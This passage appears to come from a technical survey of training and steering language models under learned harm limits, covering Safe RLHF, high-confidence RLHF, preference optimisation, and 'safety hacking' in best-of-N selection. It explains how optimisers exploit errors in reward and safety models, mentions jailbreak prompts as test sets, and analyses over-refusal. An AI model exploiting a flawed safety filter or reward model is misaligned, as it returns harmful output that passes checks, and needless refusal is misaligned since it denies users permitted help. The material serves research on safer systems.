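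Most problems are far from the worst case. The food study's network had one layer of 100 units, and the solver took 28 seconds on average with the hull included. Ensembles of complex models can take much longer. With 25 gradient-boosting models, the average was over two hours and the slowest run took almost 27 hours.

Fang and Serra explain that fewer inputs also help. Five units in one layer have 32 combinations in principle, but at most 16 can occur if the network has only two inputs. Setting small weights to zero after training speeds up the solver too, and a large enough network can often lose half its weights without becoming less accurate. They still advise trying a linear regression before any neural network.

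### What carries over to AI behaviour

Solvers of this kind suit behaviours that a modest number of variables can describe completely, such as a car controller with settings for speed, passing distance and braking. They also suit a lottery over versions of a chatbot, since its only variables are the probabilities of choosing each version. Most of the applications that Fang and Serra list are physical systems such as chemical plants and power grids. Palatability is a rare example of a learned human judgement.

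These methods are hard to apply to a chatbot's individual answers. A cost model built on a language model has billions of parameters, far more than the modest networks that Fang and Serra have in mind. Many recent language models also use units that a solver can't represent exactly with linear constraints. The convex hull has no obvious counterpart either, because text can't be averaged directly. A designer can convert answers into lists of numbers and average those, but the result may not correspond to any text.

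Safety margins and agreement among several models don't require a solver, so a designer can also use them when choosing among answers sampled from a language model. The errors in the food study also suggest that people should judge a sample of the answers such a system selects, as well as a random sample of all its answers.

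## Training and steering language models under a learned harm limit

No solver can search through every answer a chatbot might write, but a designer can train the language model itself to give helpful answers within a harm limit. For a prompt x and an answer y, the cost model c(x, y) scores harm as before, and a reward model r(x, y), fitted to comparisons of helpfulness, predicts how helpful the answer is. The policy π is the language model, which gives every possible answer a probability. The task is to

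maximise E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π, π_ref) subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ,

where E averages over prompts and the model's answers to them.

The KL term keeps π close to a reference model π_ref, usually the language model before this stage of training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over π's answers. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and a larger β penalises departures from π_ref more heavily. Chittepu and colleagues note that answers tend to get worse when training maximises a learned reward without such a term.

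In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues start with a harm limit that every answer to every prompt must meet. Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce this, so they limit the average harm score instead.

### One training step

Safe RLHF alternates between changing the language model and changing the Lagrange multiplier λ, which is the current price of harm.

1. The language model writes two answers to each prompt in a batch.
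2. The reward model and the cost model score each finished answer.
3. Proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, makes answers more probable if they scored better than expected and less probable if they scored worse. It gives no further credit once the probability of a token (a word or part of a word) has moved 10% in the favoured direction.
4. The algorithm compares a moving average of recent costs with the limit and adjusts λ.

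Apart from the KL term, the score used in the third step is (r − λc)/(1 + λ). Dividing by 1 + λ stops the scores from growing as λ rises. Suppose the model writes a full answer and a cautious one to the same risky prompt.

| Answer | Helpfulness r | Cost c | Score at λ = 0.2 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 3 | 2 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Cautious | 1 | −4 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Training favours the full answer when the penalty for harm is low and the cautious one when it is high. Dai and colleagues also keep training the model on ordinary instructions during this stage, which helps preserve the quality of its answers.

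### Two multiplier updates

The rule for the multiplier is

ln λ_new = ln λ + α·λ·(average cost − τ),

where α sets the speed of adjustment. In the third round of their experiment, Dai and colleagues used a limit τ of −3, an α of 0.04 and a starting λ of 1. Suppose the average cost is −1, which is 2 above the limit. Then ln λ rises from 0 to 0.04 × 1 × 2 = 0.08, so λ becomes 1.083. If the average cost then falls to −4, which is 1 below the limit, ln λ changes by 0.04 × 1.083 × (−1) = −0.043, and λ falls to 1.037.

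The logarithm keeps the multiplier λ above zero, but it also makes λ grow slowly when it is small. An excess of 2 raises λ by 8.3% when λ = 1, but by only 0.8% when λ = 0.1. After a long stretch of harmless answers has pushed λ down, a new kind of harmful answer could therefore persist for many updates before the penalty on it rises much.

### The 2023 experiment

Dai and colleagues trained the language model Alpaca-7B in the three rounds described earlier, fitting a new reward model and a new cost model in each. The second and third rounds included prompts from attacks on the current model.

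Paid annotators judged 53% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the test prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Evaluators also compared answers from different models in pairs, and the researchers converted the results into chess-style Elo scores. With human evaluators, the final model scored 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness, which correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. With GPT-4 as the evaluator, the gains were 245 and 268. Some of the test prompts came from the same attacks as the training prompts, so the 2.45% figure may not hold for new kinds of attack.

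Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100 in place of the adjustable multiplier. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one aim at the expense of the other, and weights of 1 and 2 did worse than Safe RLHF. The tested weights leave large gaps, such as between 2 and 5, so an untested weight might have done about as well as Safe RLHF.

Later tests gave mixed results. Du and colleagues compared the final model with several newer ones on test prompts from the same project, and it still had the best combination of helpfulness and harmlessness scores. However, the scores came from the project's own reward and cost models, which probably favoured a model trained against similar ones. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) tested Safe RLHF on 120 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safety training,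 and their own cost model classified 98 of its answers as unsafe. Neither scoring model is neutral, since each came from the kind of training that its test favoured.

### Testing the model before release

Safe RLHF steers the average cost towards the limit, so the finished model may slightly exceed it. To address this, Chittepu and colleagues' high-confidence RLHF tightens the limit during training and then tests the finished model on prompts not used in training.

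The test adds a margin for sampling error to the average cost. Suppose the model answers 4,000 held-out prompts with an average cost of −0.10 and a standard deviation of 4, and the limit is 0. The standard error is 4/√4,000 = 0.063. To keep the chance of a false pass at 10% or less, the test adds 1.28 standard errors, or 0.08. The upper bound is then −0.02, so the model passes. If the average were −0.05, the bound would be +0.03, and the algorithm would return "No Solution Found" instead of a model. The designer can then go back to an earlier model or collect more data.

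The margin during training is much wider. With batches of 128 answers and the same spread of costs, the formula and settings that Chittepu and colleagues used would require an average cost of about −2. They make the limit this strict because training evaluates many versions of the model on the same data, and one of them may look safe by luck.

The guarantee is that the whole procedure has at most a 10% chance of returning a model over the harm limit. A model that passes the test could still have a more than 10% chance of being over the limit. If all 100 training runs produced unsafe models and 10 of those passed by luck, the guarantee would hold even though every returned model was unsafe. The proof requires independent test answers, an approximately normally distributed sample average, and the same mix of prompts in testing and in use.

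The certificate still covers only the learned cost. If the cost model fails to recognise a kind of dangerous advice and scores it −2, testing on more prompts narrows the margin of error but doesn't correct the score. To certify what people would find acceptable, the designer would have to run the same test on people's verdicts.

Chittepu and colleagues trained three small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. In 30 training runs with the smallest one, the procedure never returned a model over the limit. This supports the guarantee, because 30 successes in a row would have only a 4% probability if the true failure rate were 10%. But every candidate passed the test, so the runs do not show how well the test rejects bad candidates. In another experiment, with one run at each of five limits, high-confidence RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest, −9 and −12.

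A GPT-4 model also compared the two methods' answers to 100 new prompts. With LLaMA3.2-3B as the language model, it rated the high-confidence answers less harmful in 46 cases and more harmful in 29, with 25 ties. It rated them more helpful in 55 cases and less helpful in 30. A tighter limit cannot raise the highest reward achievable in training, so the gain in helpfulness must have another cause, such as a difference in how the training ran. Chance could plausibly explain the small lead in harmlessness.

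### Preference optimisation instead of reinforcement learning

Safe RLHF trains a reward model, a cost model and a language model, which takes a lot of memory. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids a separate reward model by training the language model on comparisons directly. It uses the fact that, for any reward r, the best policy near the reference model satisfies

r(x, y) = β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + a term that depends only on x.

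The last term cancels when people compare two answers to the same prompt. A designer can therefore adjust π until its probabilities predict people's choices.

With a harm limit, the policy should instead maximise r − λc, but nobody has given comparisons on that combined scale. One earlier remedy, constrained DPO, uses reward and cost models to generate artificial comparisons on the combined scale, so it still has to train both. Du and colleagues found a way to do without them. They first train a model π_r on helpfulness comparisons alone, then train the final model π on harm comparisons. If people judge y more harmful than z, the loss for that pair is

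−log σ( (β/λ)·[log(π_r(y|x)/π(y|x)) − log(π_r(z|x)/π(z|x))] ).

The loss falls when the final model has lower odds of writing y instead of z than the helpful model does. For example, suppose people judge y more harmful than z 82% of the time, which corresponds to a cost difference of 1.5. With β = 1 and λ = 2, the loss is lowest when these odds are e³, or about 20, times lower than in the helpful model. With λ = 1, they would be only 4.5 times lower.

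The version of the algorithm with a proof trains a new model for each value of λ, samples answers from it, and asks several people whether each answer is safe. If 73% of people call an answer unsafe, its estimated harm score is 1. The algorithm raises λ if the average score is above the limit and lowers it if the average is below. At the end, it picks one of the trained models at random. Ten rounds with 100 answers each and 50 judgements per answer would take 50,000 judgements.

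The guarantee for this version applies to the true cost behind people's judgements rather than a fitted cost model. With enough data, rounds and judgements, both the excess over the limit and the loss of helpfulness shrink towards zero. This assumes that all annotators share one cost function and that their errors follow the logistic curve. The error bound grows with the number of possible prompts multiplied by the number of possible answers. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible prompts of just ten tokens, so the bound is too large to be useful for a real chatbot.

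Du and colleagues tested two simpler versions. One kept λ fixed at 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the other adjusted it using a public cost model from the Safe RLHF project instead of people. Both started from Alpaca-7B. On the Safe RLHF project's test prompts, the fixed versions with λ of 2 or more outperformed most other methods and roughly matched P-SACPO, another method based on DPO, but did worse than the 2023 model. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, both versions outperformed every other model tested. The fixed versions fit on a single graphics processor with 96 gigabytes of memory, which is too little for Safe RLHF.

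Dai and colleagues trained their model only on single exchanges, although harm can also build up over a conversation. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes two algorithms for interactions that continue indefinitely and proves that they converge to the best policy within the limit. These algorithms also work without fitted reward models. Some methods run slightly altered policies during training to collect feedback on them. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires each of these policies, as well as the main one, to meet the harm limits.

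### A fixed penalty and a different cost model

Pandit and colleagues object to the adjustable multiplier because it makes training unstable and guarantees the limit only on average over the training rounds. Their method, CS-RLHF, keeps λ fixed and maximises

E[r] − λ·max(E[c] − τ, 0).

This is the proportional penalty on slack discussed earlier, applied to the average cost. The best policy within the limit incurs no penalty, so a policy that scores at least as well must gain at least as much reward as it loses to the penalty. Its excess over the limit is therefore at most its gain in reward divided by λ. If rewards lie between 0 and 10, a λ of 1,000 keeps the excess to at most 0.01.

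Pandit and colleagues state the theorem for rewards between −R and R, where a λ of at least R/ε is supposed to keep the excess to at most ε. But the gain in reward can reach 2R, so λ must be at least 2R/ε. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best possible policy, which nobody can check for a language model. In their experiments, Pandit and colleagues used a moderate λ and did not calculate R. The theorem therefore does not certify the model they trained, despite the method's name, and even where it applies, it covers only average learned cost.

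#### Labels instead of comparisons

CS-RLHF also replaces Safe RLHF's cost model with a classifier trained on 2,500 prompts and answers that people labelled safe or unsafe. Pandit and colleagues argue that training on comparisons can make the cost model rate a safe answer as unsafe merely because it is slightly worse than other safe answers. They expect the comparisons to outweigh the labels, since five answers give ten comparisons but only five labels.

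This count does not match the loss that Dai and colleagues describe, which includes a label term for each answer in every comparison. Suppose all the answers are safe and the highest-cost answer has a cost of zero or more. In each pair containing that answer, the comparison pushes its cost up with a force of at most 1/2, while its label pushes it down with a force of at least 1/2. If the scores can vary freely, fitting this loss therefore does not leave a safe answer on the unsafe side. A real cost model can still misclassify safe answers, but it would have to be for another reason, such as too little data about harmless uses of alarming words.

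Pandit and colleagues do have evidence that Safe RLHF's cost model misclassifies safe answers. They collected Safe RLHF's answers to 1,000 prompts. Their own classifier accepted 786 answers, and human experts confirmed that 714 of those were safe. The cost model accepted only 94, of which the experts confirmed 86, so it recognised at most 12% of the safe answers. In the 2023 tests, the cost model had matched 86% of the labels. The new prompts came from a dataset built around jailbreaks and harmless uses of sensitive terms, which may explain part of the drop. Pandit and colleagues' classifier was trained on the same kind of data, so the comparison favours it.

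In the 2023 experiment, by contrast, Dai and colleagues used a safety classifier's score as the cost and found that it reduced harm much less than their combined model did. The two teams used different training data and different classifiers, and CS-RLHF changes both the cost model and the penalty, so its results don't show which kind of cost model is better.

Human evaluators compared CS-RLHF with three other methods on 1,172 prompts. The table gives the share of comparisons that CS-RLHF won, counting a tie as half a win. SACPO applies preference optimisation for each of the two aims in turn, and P-SACPO is a variant of it.

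| Compared with | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 54% | 59% |
| SACPO | 60% | 52% |
| P-SACPO | 57% | 51% |

The paper's abstract reports about 60% for both helpfulness and harmlessness, but only two of the six results come close to that. Against P-SACPO, 948 of the harmlessness comparisons were ties. On the 120 jailbreak prompts, CS-RLHF gave 106 safe answers and Safe RLHF gave 22. This is the largest difference in the study, but the cost model used to train CS-RLHF also judged which answers were safe.

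### What an average over prompts hides

Suppose 90% of a model's answers have a cost of −5 and the other 10% have a cost of +5. The average is −4, so the model meets a limit of −3 even though one answer in ten is well into the unsafe range. A stricter limit makes harmful answers less likely but does not cap their number.

The average also depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose a model's answers have an average cost of −5 on ordinary prompts and +1 on risky ones. With equal numbers of both, the average is −2, which exceeds a limit of −3. If ordinary prompts make up 80% of the mix, the average is −3.8 and the same model meets the limit. Dai and colleagues adjusted the mix in each round, so a limit of −3 meant something slightly different in the second round than in the third.

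Pandit and colleagues kept the limit on the average because limiting every answer would make training depend on the worst case and become brittle. One alternative is to give each training example its own multiplier, as Hounie and colleagues do. Another is to constrain the whole distribution of harm scores, as the 2026 method RAD does. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) describe RAD's condition as dominance. RAD enforces it with optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement.

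In its simplest form, dominance means that for every cost level, the share of answers above that level is no larger than in a chosen comparison distribution. If 5% of the comparison answers have a cost above zero, a model with 10% of its answers at +5 fails, however low its average cost. The comparison distribution replaces the threshold, so someone has to justify choosing it. Dominance also relies on learned costs, so it can't correct a cost model that gives a harmful answer a low score.

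### Steering without retraining

Retraining takes a lot of compute, and a designer may have to repeat it whenever the limit changes. Lagrangian reward augmentation applies the limit while the system is choosing its answer and leaves the language model unchanged. For a given λ, the best policy near the reference model multiplies each answer's probability under that model by exp((r − λc)/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. The designer only has to find the right λ, using a small set of prompts with several sampled answers to each.

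Suppose the unchanged model is equally likely to write a harmful answer, with reward r = 2 and cost c = 2, or a safe one, with r = 1 and c = −1. Let β be 1 and the limit on average cost be 0. Average cost never rises as λ increases, so a binary search can find the value of λ that meets the limit.

| λ | Probability of the harmful answer | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 1.19 |
| 1 | 12% | −0.64 |
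| 0.5 | 38% | 0.13 |
| 0.75 | 22% | −0.33 |
| 0.564 | 33% | 0.00 |

The adjusted policy meets the limit exactly and still gives the harmful answer a third of the time.

A real system can't calculate these probabilities for every possible text. One practical method is best-of-N selection, which samples N answers and returns the one with the highest r − λc. Chittepu and colleagues say that the link between λ and the limit carries over directly to methods that sample whole answers. Strictly, the link holds for the adjusted policy, which best-of-N selection only approximates. If the unchanged model wrote the harmful answer 90% of the time, two samples would both be harmful 81% of the time. The average cost would be at least 1.4, well over the limit, whatever the value of λ. More samples would reduce this cost, so the designer has to check the cost of the answers the system returns.

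Other methods adjust the probability of each token as the model writes. Chittepu and colleagues call their λ a principled heuristic for these methods, without an exact guarantee, because the cost of a partial answer depends on how it will continue. They also prove a bound on the error from estimating λ with a limited number of prompts and answers, assuming that the prompts resemble those in real use and that the reward and cost models stay fixed. In their experiments, the method improved the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. Best-of-N selection gave the best results among the methods that leave the model unchanged and came close to retraining by preference optimisation.

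### Refusing too much

A chatbot that refuses every request can easily meet a harm limit. Only the helpfulness reward discourages refusals, and its share of the training score shrinks as λ rises. A wide safety margin, like the one in high-confidence RLHF, therefore makes the model more likely to refuse harmless requests (over-refusal).

Pandit and colleagues examined this with XSTest, a benchmark of 450 prompts that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound alarming. The score rises when a model answers the harmless prompts and refuses the harmful ones. When humans judged the answers, Safe RLHF scored 0.89 and CS-RLHF scored 0.92. When Safe RLHF's cost model judged the same answers, the scores were 0.07 and 0.32. When the new classifier judged them, the scores were 0.91 and 0.96, much closer to those based on human judgments.

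On the benchmark, the cost models differ greatly, but the language models trained with them differ only slightly. This may be because training responds mainly to differences in cost between answers, so a cost model that rates almost everything as too harmful can still rank answers usefully. In that case, the cost model's threshold would be wrong, and a filter that blocked every answer with a cost above zero would refuse far more often than the language model does.

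The labels can also encourage over-refusal. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could realistically pick a basic lock, and the response suggests calling a locksmith or waiting. Safe RLHF's cost model wrongly rates this response as unsafe. The new classifier rates it as safe, but the response doesn't help the novelist. Pandit and colleagues label any information that could assist a crime as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose, so a realistic description of picking the lock might count as harmful. Whether a refusal is excessive here depends on whether the stakeholders agree with that rule.

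### One project's labels

Much of this research takes its definition of harm from the same source. Du and colleagues trained on the Safe RLHF project's data and scored their models with its reward and cost models. Chittepu and colleagues trained the reward and cost models for high-confidence RLHF on data from an earlier project, whose labelling method Safe RLHF followed. Pandit and colleagues collected their own harm labels, so their study is a more independent check on the definition of harm.

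Dai and colleagues recruited annotators through a single local company. About 200 people applied, and the 70 who qualified had to match the researchers' answer key at least 90% of the time, so the labels partly reflect the researchers' own judgement. One of the 14 categories of harm is "Controversial Topics, Politics". A cost model trained on these labels may assign a higher cost to political discussion that users in another country would find acceptable. Methods that use the same labels can all make this mistake, so comparing them with each other would not reveal it.

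The results also do not allow a ranking of the methods. The high-confidence experiments used a new version of Safe RLHF, with smaller language models and a cost model fitted without safety labels, while Du and colleagues used the 2023 model itself. A GPT-4 model judged the answers in the high-confidence experiments, and the project's scoring models judged them in Du and colleagues' experiments. Pandit and colleagues used human evaluators and a third set of prompts. A fair comparison would start every method from the same language model and have the same people judge the answers, using prompts and harm labels that none of the methods had trained on.

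## How optimisation exploits errors in a learned constraint

Suppose a learned filter judges 1,000 behaviours, 100 of which are unacceptable. It rejects 95 of those and admits all 900 acceptable ones. The filter is right 99.5% of the time, and only five of the 905 admitted behaviours are unacceptable, so a system that picked one at random would choose an unacceptable one about once in 180 tries. An optimiser instead picks the admitted behaviour with the most benefit. If harmful behaviours tend to bring more benefit, as in the example with options A, B and C, those five may all rank near the top, and the optimiser may choose one of them every time.

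Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes a worse guide once somebody starts optimising it. People usually apply it to the objective. For example, a system that maximises a flawed helpfulness score can end up less helpful. A flawed constraint fails differently, because pushing the harm score further below the limit doesn't improve the objective. Instead, the optimiser can improve the objective by choosing highly beneficial behaviour that the limit should have excluded but didn't.

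### A margin that covers random cases

Conformal prediction uses held-out data to set a safety margin against the model's errors. To cover 90% of cases, the designer measures the model's error on each held-out case and picks a margin that about 90% of the errors do not exceed. The guarantee applies to new cases drawn at random from the same source. *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this guarantee places no limit on how often an optimiser's choice is unacceptable.

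Their proof uses a square of possible decisions, which we can treat as car rides. Let closeness to cyclists, u, and speed, v, each range from 0 to 1, with every combination equally likely in the data. Passengers accept a ride if u + v ≤ 1, but the learned model leaves out closeness and requires only v ≤ 1. Its error on any ride is therefore u. Tightening the learned limit by a margin of 0.9 covers the error on 90% of random rides and lowers the maximum permitted speed to 0.1.

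The optimiser then drives at 0.1, the highest speed the constraint allows. If the task also rewards passing closely, the optimiser sets u to 1, and the total of 1.1 is unacceptable. If the task rewards keeping away, it sets u to 0 and the ride is acceptable. The failure rate equals the share of tasks that reward passing closely, which could be anything from 0 to 100%. Raising the coverage to 99% widens the margin and reduces the total on a failed ride to 1.01, but it doesn't change the failure rate.

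Thind and colleagues also found that in simulated engineering problems, including water networks and chemical reactors, a margin that covered about 90% of random inputs covered as few as 17% of the decisions the optimiser returned.

This casts doubt on a guarantee in *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025), which builds a conformal margin into a solver's constraints. As Thind and colleagues describe it, the proof assumes that, given whether a decision is truly acceptable, whether the constraint admits it is independent of whether the margin covers the model's error. The driving example breaks this assumption, because the margin fails to cover the model's error on every unacceptable ride that the constraint admits.

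Statisticians can often restore a guarantee for unusual new cases by giving more weight to the old cases that resemble them. Thind and colleagues prove that they cannot do this when the learned constraint is what stops the optimiser from going further, because the chosen decision then lies exactly on the constraint's boundary, where random data almost never fall. In two of their problems, 64% and 70% of the returned decisions were on the boundary.

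### Contamination and amplification

The same problem arises when a chatbot chooses among sampled answers. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study a common procedure with three steps:

1. A language model writes N responses to a prompt.
2. A safety model scores them, and the system discards those that score below a threshold.
3. A reward model ranks the rest, and the system returns the one with the highest reward. If no response passes the filter, the system gives no answer.

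Safety hacking occurs when the returned response passes the filter but is unsafe. Despite the name, it can happen without an attacker or any intention on the system's part. Wachi and colleagues distinguish two causes. Contamination is the share of responses admitted by the filter that are unsafe. Amplification is the further increase in the chance of returning an unsafe response when the system picks among the admitted responses by reward instead of at random.

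In the boundary case, 1% of sampled responses are unsafe, pass the filter and have a higher reward than every safe response. The system returns an unsafe response whenever a sample of N responses contains at least one of these, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^N. The table also shows the result for a filter that admits a tenth as many unsafe responses.

| Samples N | 1% of samples | 0.1% of samples |
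|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

These figures are minimums, because unsafe responses with lower rewards may sometimes be selected too. Cutting the filter's false acceptances to a tenth allows only about ten times as many samples at the same risk. Average accuracy is a poor guide to this risk. Wachi and colleagues construct cases in which the average errors of both the safety model and the reward model shrink towards zero, yet a large enough sample still makes an unsafe choice almost certain.

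### When more samples raise the risk

Unsafe responses don't have to outscore every safe one for this to happen. What matters is which group supplies the very highest rewards. For a reward level t, let a(t) be the probability that a sampled response is safe, passes the filter and has a reward above t, and let b(t) be the same probability for an unsafe response. The risk approaches 100% if, as N grows, some rising or fixed level t satisfies both

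N·a(t) → 0 and N·b(t) → ∞.

N·a(t) and N·b(t) are the expected numbers of safe and unsafe responses above the level, respectively. The condition therefore means that a large sample contains many unsafe responses above the level and practically no safe ones.

Wachi and colleagues also give bounds for a finite sample. If the expected numbers of safe and unsafe responses above some level are 0.1 and 3, the system returns an unsafe response at least 0.9 × (1 − e⁻³) ≈ 86% of the time. If the two numbers are swapped, it does so at most 0.1 + e⁻³ ≈ 15% of the time. A designer can estimate both expected numbers from labelled samples before increasing N.

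Unsafe responses can be selected even when they are worse on average. If the reward model's errors are normally distributed and vary more for unsafe responses than for safe ones, the largest overestimates in a large sample will belong to unsafe responses. More samples do not raise the risk if the filter admits no unsafe responses or if safe responses dominate the top of the ranking, and in the second case they can lower it.

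The condition may also hold for only some prompts. If it holds for 5% of them, the overall rate eventually reaches at least 5% but need not approach 100%.

### Limiting how far selection can concentrate

One way to limit amplification is to stop the system from concentrating its choices on a few responses. Let p(y) be the probability of response y if the system picks at random among admitted responses, and π(y) its probability under the actual selection rule. The coverage coefficient is

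C = Σ π(y)²/p(y).

It equals 1 for a random choice and 2 for a rule that picks at random from the top half. Picking the best of n admitted responses gives a coefficient of n²/(2n − 1) if there are no ties, or about n/2 for large n. If κ is the contamination, Wachi and colleagues prove that

unsafe share of selected responses ≤ κ + √((C − 1)·κ·(1 − κ)).

For a contamination of 1% and a coefficient of 2, the limit is 0.01 + √0.0099, or about 11%. A rule can reach this limit by making every unsafe response about eleven times as likely as before and every safe one about a tenth less likely. Picking from the top half has the same coefficient, but it can at most double the unsafe share to 2%. The limit is higher because it covers the worst rule with that coefficient.

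Constrained pessimistic sampling keeps C low by design. It maximises the average reward minus (β/2)·(C − 1), where β sets the strength of the penalty on concentration. After clipping the rewards to a fixed range, the system gives each admitted response a weight of

max(0, (reward − m)/β),

and then draws one at random in proportion to the weights. It chooses the cut-off m so that the weights average 1. The coefficient can never exceed 1 plus the range of the clipped rewards divided by β, however many responses the system samples.

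Suppose the filter admits four responses with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4.

| Reward | Random choice | Pessimistic, β = 4 | Pessimistic, β = 1 | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 22% | 8% | 0% |
| 3 | 25% | 28% | 33% | 0% |
| 4 | 25% | 34% | 58% | 100% |

If the response with a reward of 4 is the false acceptance, pessimistic sampling with β = 4 cuts the chance of returning it from 100% to 34%. But if the response with a reward of 1 is the unsafe one, the same method returns it 16% of the time, while picking the response with the highest reward never does. Because the method has no information about which response is unsafe, it lowers the risk when the reward model favours unsafe responses and raises it when the reward model favours safe ones.

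### From a toy problem to language models

Wachi and colleagues first simulated a filter that admitted 40% of candidates. One in forty of those admitted was unsafe. Safe candidates had a true reward of 0.8 and unsafe ones 0.2. The reward model's errors had a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe candidates and 1.0 for unsafe ones. As N rose from 1 to 8,192, the share of unsafe choices rose from 2.3% to 99.96%, and the average true reward fell from 0.79 to 0.20. Choosing at random among admitted candidates kept the unsafe share near its starting level. When the researchers set the standard deviation to 0.2 for both groups, the unsafe share fell to zero by N = 32.

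Pessimistic sampling with β = 1 kept the unsafe share between 1.5% and 2.4% at every sample size. The coverage bound alone would have allowed up to about 34%, so the low share was mostly due to the features of this particular problem rather than the guarantee. At N = 8,192, lowering β to 0.1 raised the share to 4%, and lowering it to 0.02 raised the share to 15%, as the method came closer to picking the highest reward.

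For the language-model experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 responses to each of 714 test prompts from three collections of harmful requests. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, admitted responses it rated at least 95% likely to be safe. The reward model was Beaver, the helpfulness model from the Safe RLHF project. A separate classifier, taken from the HarmBench benchmark, labelled which returned responses were unsafe. All the rates below exclude prompts that got no answer.

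| Filter and reward model | Unsafe at N = 1 | Unsafe at N = 256 | No safe response available, N = 256 | Unsafe response outscored a safe one, N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma 2B, Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

With a single sample there is nothing to rank, so the rates at N = 1 come from contamination alone. As N grew, the filter more often admitted at least one safe response, which by itself would have made the system safer. However, Beaver ranked unsafe responses first often enough to outweigh this. Skywork, another reward model, did so less often, and the risk fell with the same candidates, filter and safety labels. This is good evidence that the reward model can determine whether extra samples raise or lower the risk. Beaver's training may explain its results,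 since Safe RLHF's annotators ranked a complete answer to a dangerous question as more helpful than a refusal.

With Skywork, pessimistic sampling returned unsafe responses 8.7% of the time at N = 256, compared with 6.8% for picking the highest-reward response, because it weakened the effect of a ranking that was reducing unsafe responses. With Beaver, pessimistic sampling kept the unsafe rate closer to that of random choice, as intended.

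The increases with Beaver are modest compared with the near-certainty in the theory. For ShieldGemma, the rise of 2.7 percentage points is not large relative to the standard errors of the two rates (1.0 and 1.3 points), and Wachi and colleagues treat it as qualitative support. The models are small, every prompt was adversarial, and the HarmBench classifier also makes errors. The theory also assumes independent samples. An agent that repeatedly revises its answer to raise its score might find the filter's errors faster, but neither the proofs nor the experiments cover this case.

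### Where preferences enter the system

A designer who considers false acceptances especially bad can train the filter to avoid them or adjust for them after training. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, argues that adjusting afterwards usually preserves more information. To do this, the designer trains the filter to estimate the probability that a response is acceptable, without favouring either kind of error, and then sets the threshold according to how bad each error is.

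If showing an unacceptable response carries a penalty of 9 and withholding an acceptable one carries a penalty of 1, the earlier rule for unequal errors sets the threshold at a 90% probability of being acceptable. Suppose a filter trained without these penalties correctly gives half the responses a 60% probability of being acceptable and the other half 95%. Showing only the second half has an expected penalty of 0.525 per response.

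The alternative is to weight false acceptances more heavily during training. With unlimited data and perfect training, this would lead to the same decisions. In practice, developers also penalise complicated models, and Gans argues that weighting can reduce how much training rewards fine distinctions. Suppose the filter's probabilities, once corrected for the weighting, are 70% and 85%. Neither reaches 90%, so the system withholds everything, with an expected loss of 0.775. Changing the threshold later cannot recover the cases that were 95% likely to be acceptable.

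Gans proves that training without the preference is at least as good as training with it for every later decision, if building the preference in makes additional information less valuable during training. Some common choices of weights may not meet this condition. The proof also assumes that whoever uses the probabilities applies the best threshold. Gans cites a study of radiologists who often overrode confident and well-calibrated AI predictions. He also shows that a less informative tool with the preference built in can be better when people find probabilities too hard to use.

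Building preferences into the language model itself, as reinforcement learning from human feedback does, can amplify errors in the reward. Gans models the learned reward as a mixture of true acceptability and an irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone. Suppose the language model is equally likely to write a plain response, which has a 90% chance of being acceptable, or a confident one, which has a 50% chance. If acceptability makes up 60% of the reward and tone 40%, the plain response gets a reward of 0.54 and the confident one gets 0.70.

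| Weight on staying near the original model | Probability of the confident response | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| No training on this reward | 50% | 70% |
| 1 | 54% | 68% |
| 0.1 | 83% | 57% |
| 0.02 | Almost 100% | 50% |

The weight here is the β on the KL term. Liu and colleagues explain that this term discourages the model from exploiting weaknesses in the reward. For the same reason, Gans recommends a larger weight when a designer has to build preferences into the model.

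Keeping preferences out of training makes mistakes easier to fix. If stakeholders tighten their limit, the designer can change a threshold without retraining the language model. But optimisation can still amplify errors in the constraint. Gans lists best-of-N selection among the ways to apply preferences after training, and Wachi and colleagues found safety hacking in that procedure. Gans's theorem assumes that the probabilities are accurate for the cases the system acts on. A filter can be accurate on average across responses and still greatly overestimate the acceptability of the one with the highest reward.

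### Remedies at each stage

The table shows several remedies applied to the boundary case with 500 samples, assuming that the filter admits every response and that errors by different checkers are independent.

| Remedy | What it changes | Chance of returning an unsafe response |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99% |
| New labels that remove half the false acceptances | Contamination | 92% |
| Second filter that catches 90% of them | Contamination | 39% |
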